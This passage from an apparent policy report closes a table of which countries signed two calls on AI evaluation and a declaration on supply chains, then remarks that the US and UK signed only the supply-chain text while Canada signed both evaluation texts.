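| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | No, but attended | Yes |
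| United States | No | No, but attended | Yes |

These are the first signatories, and both Calls remain open to others. Each of the ten members signed one or two of the three texts, and no more than six signed any one text. The United States and Britain, which have the access and the most experienced testers, signed only the declaration on supply chains. Only Canada signed both texts on evaluation, and it has no documented model runs in the Network's exercises.
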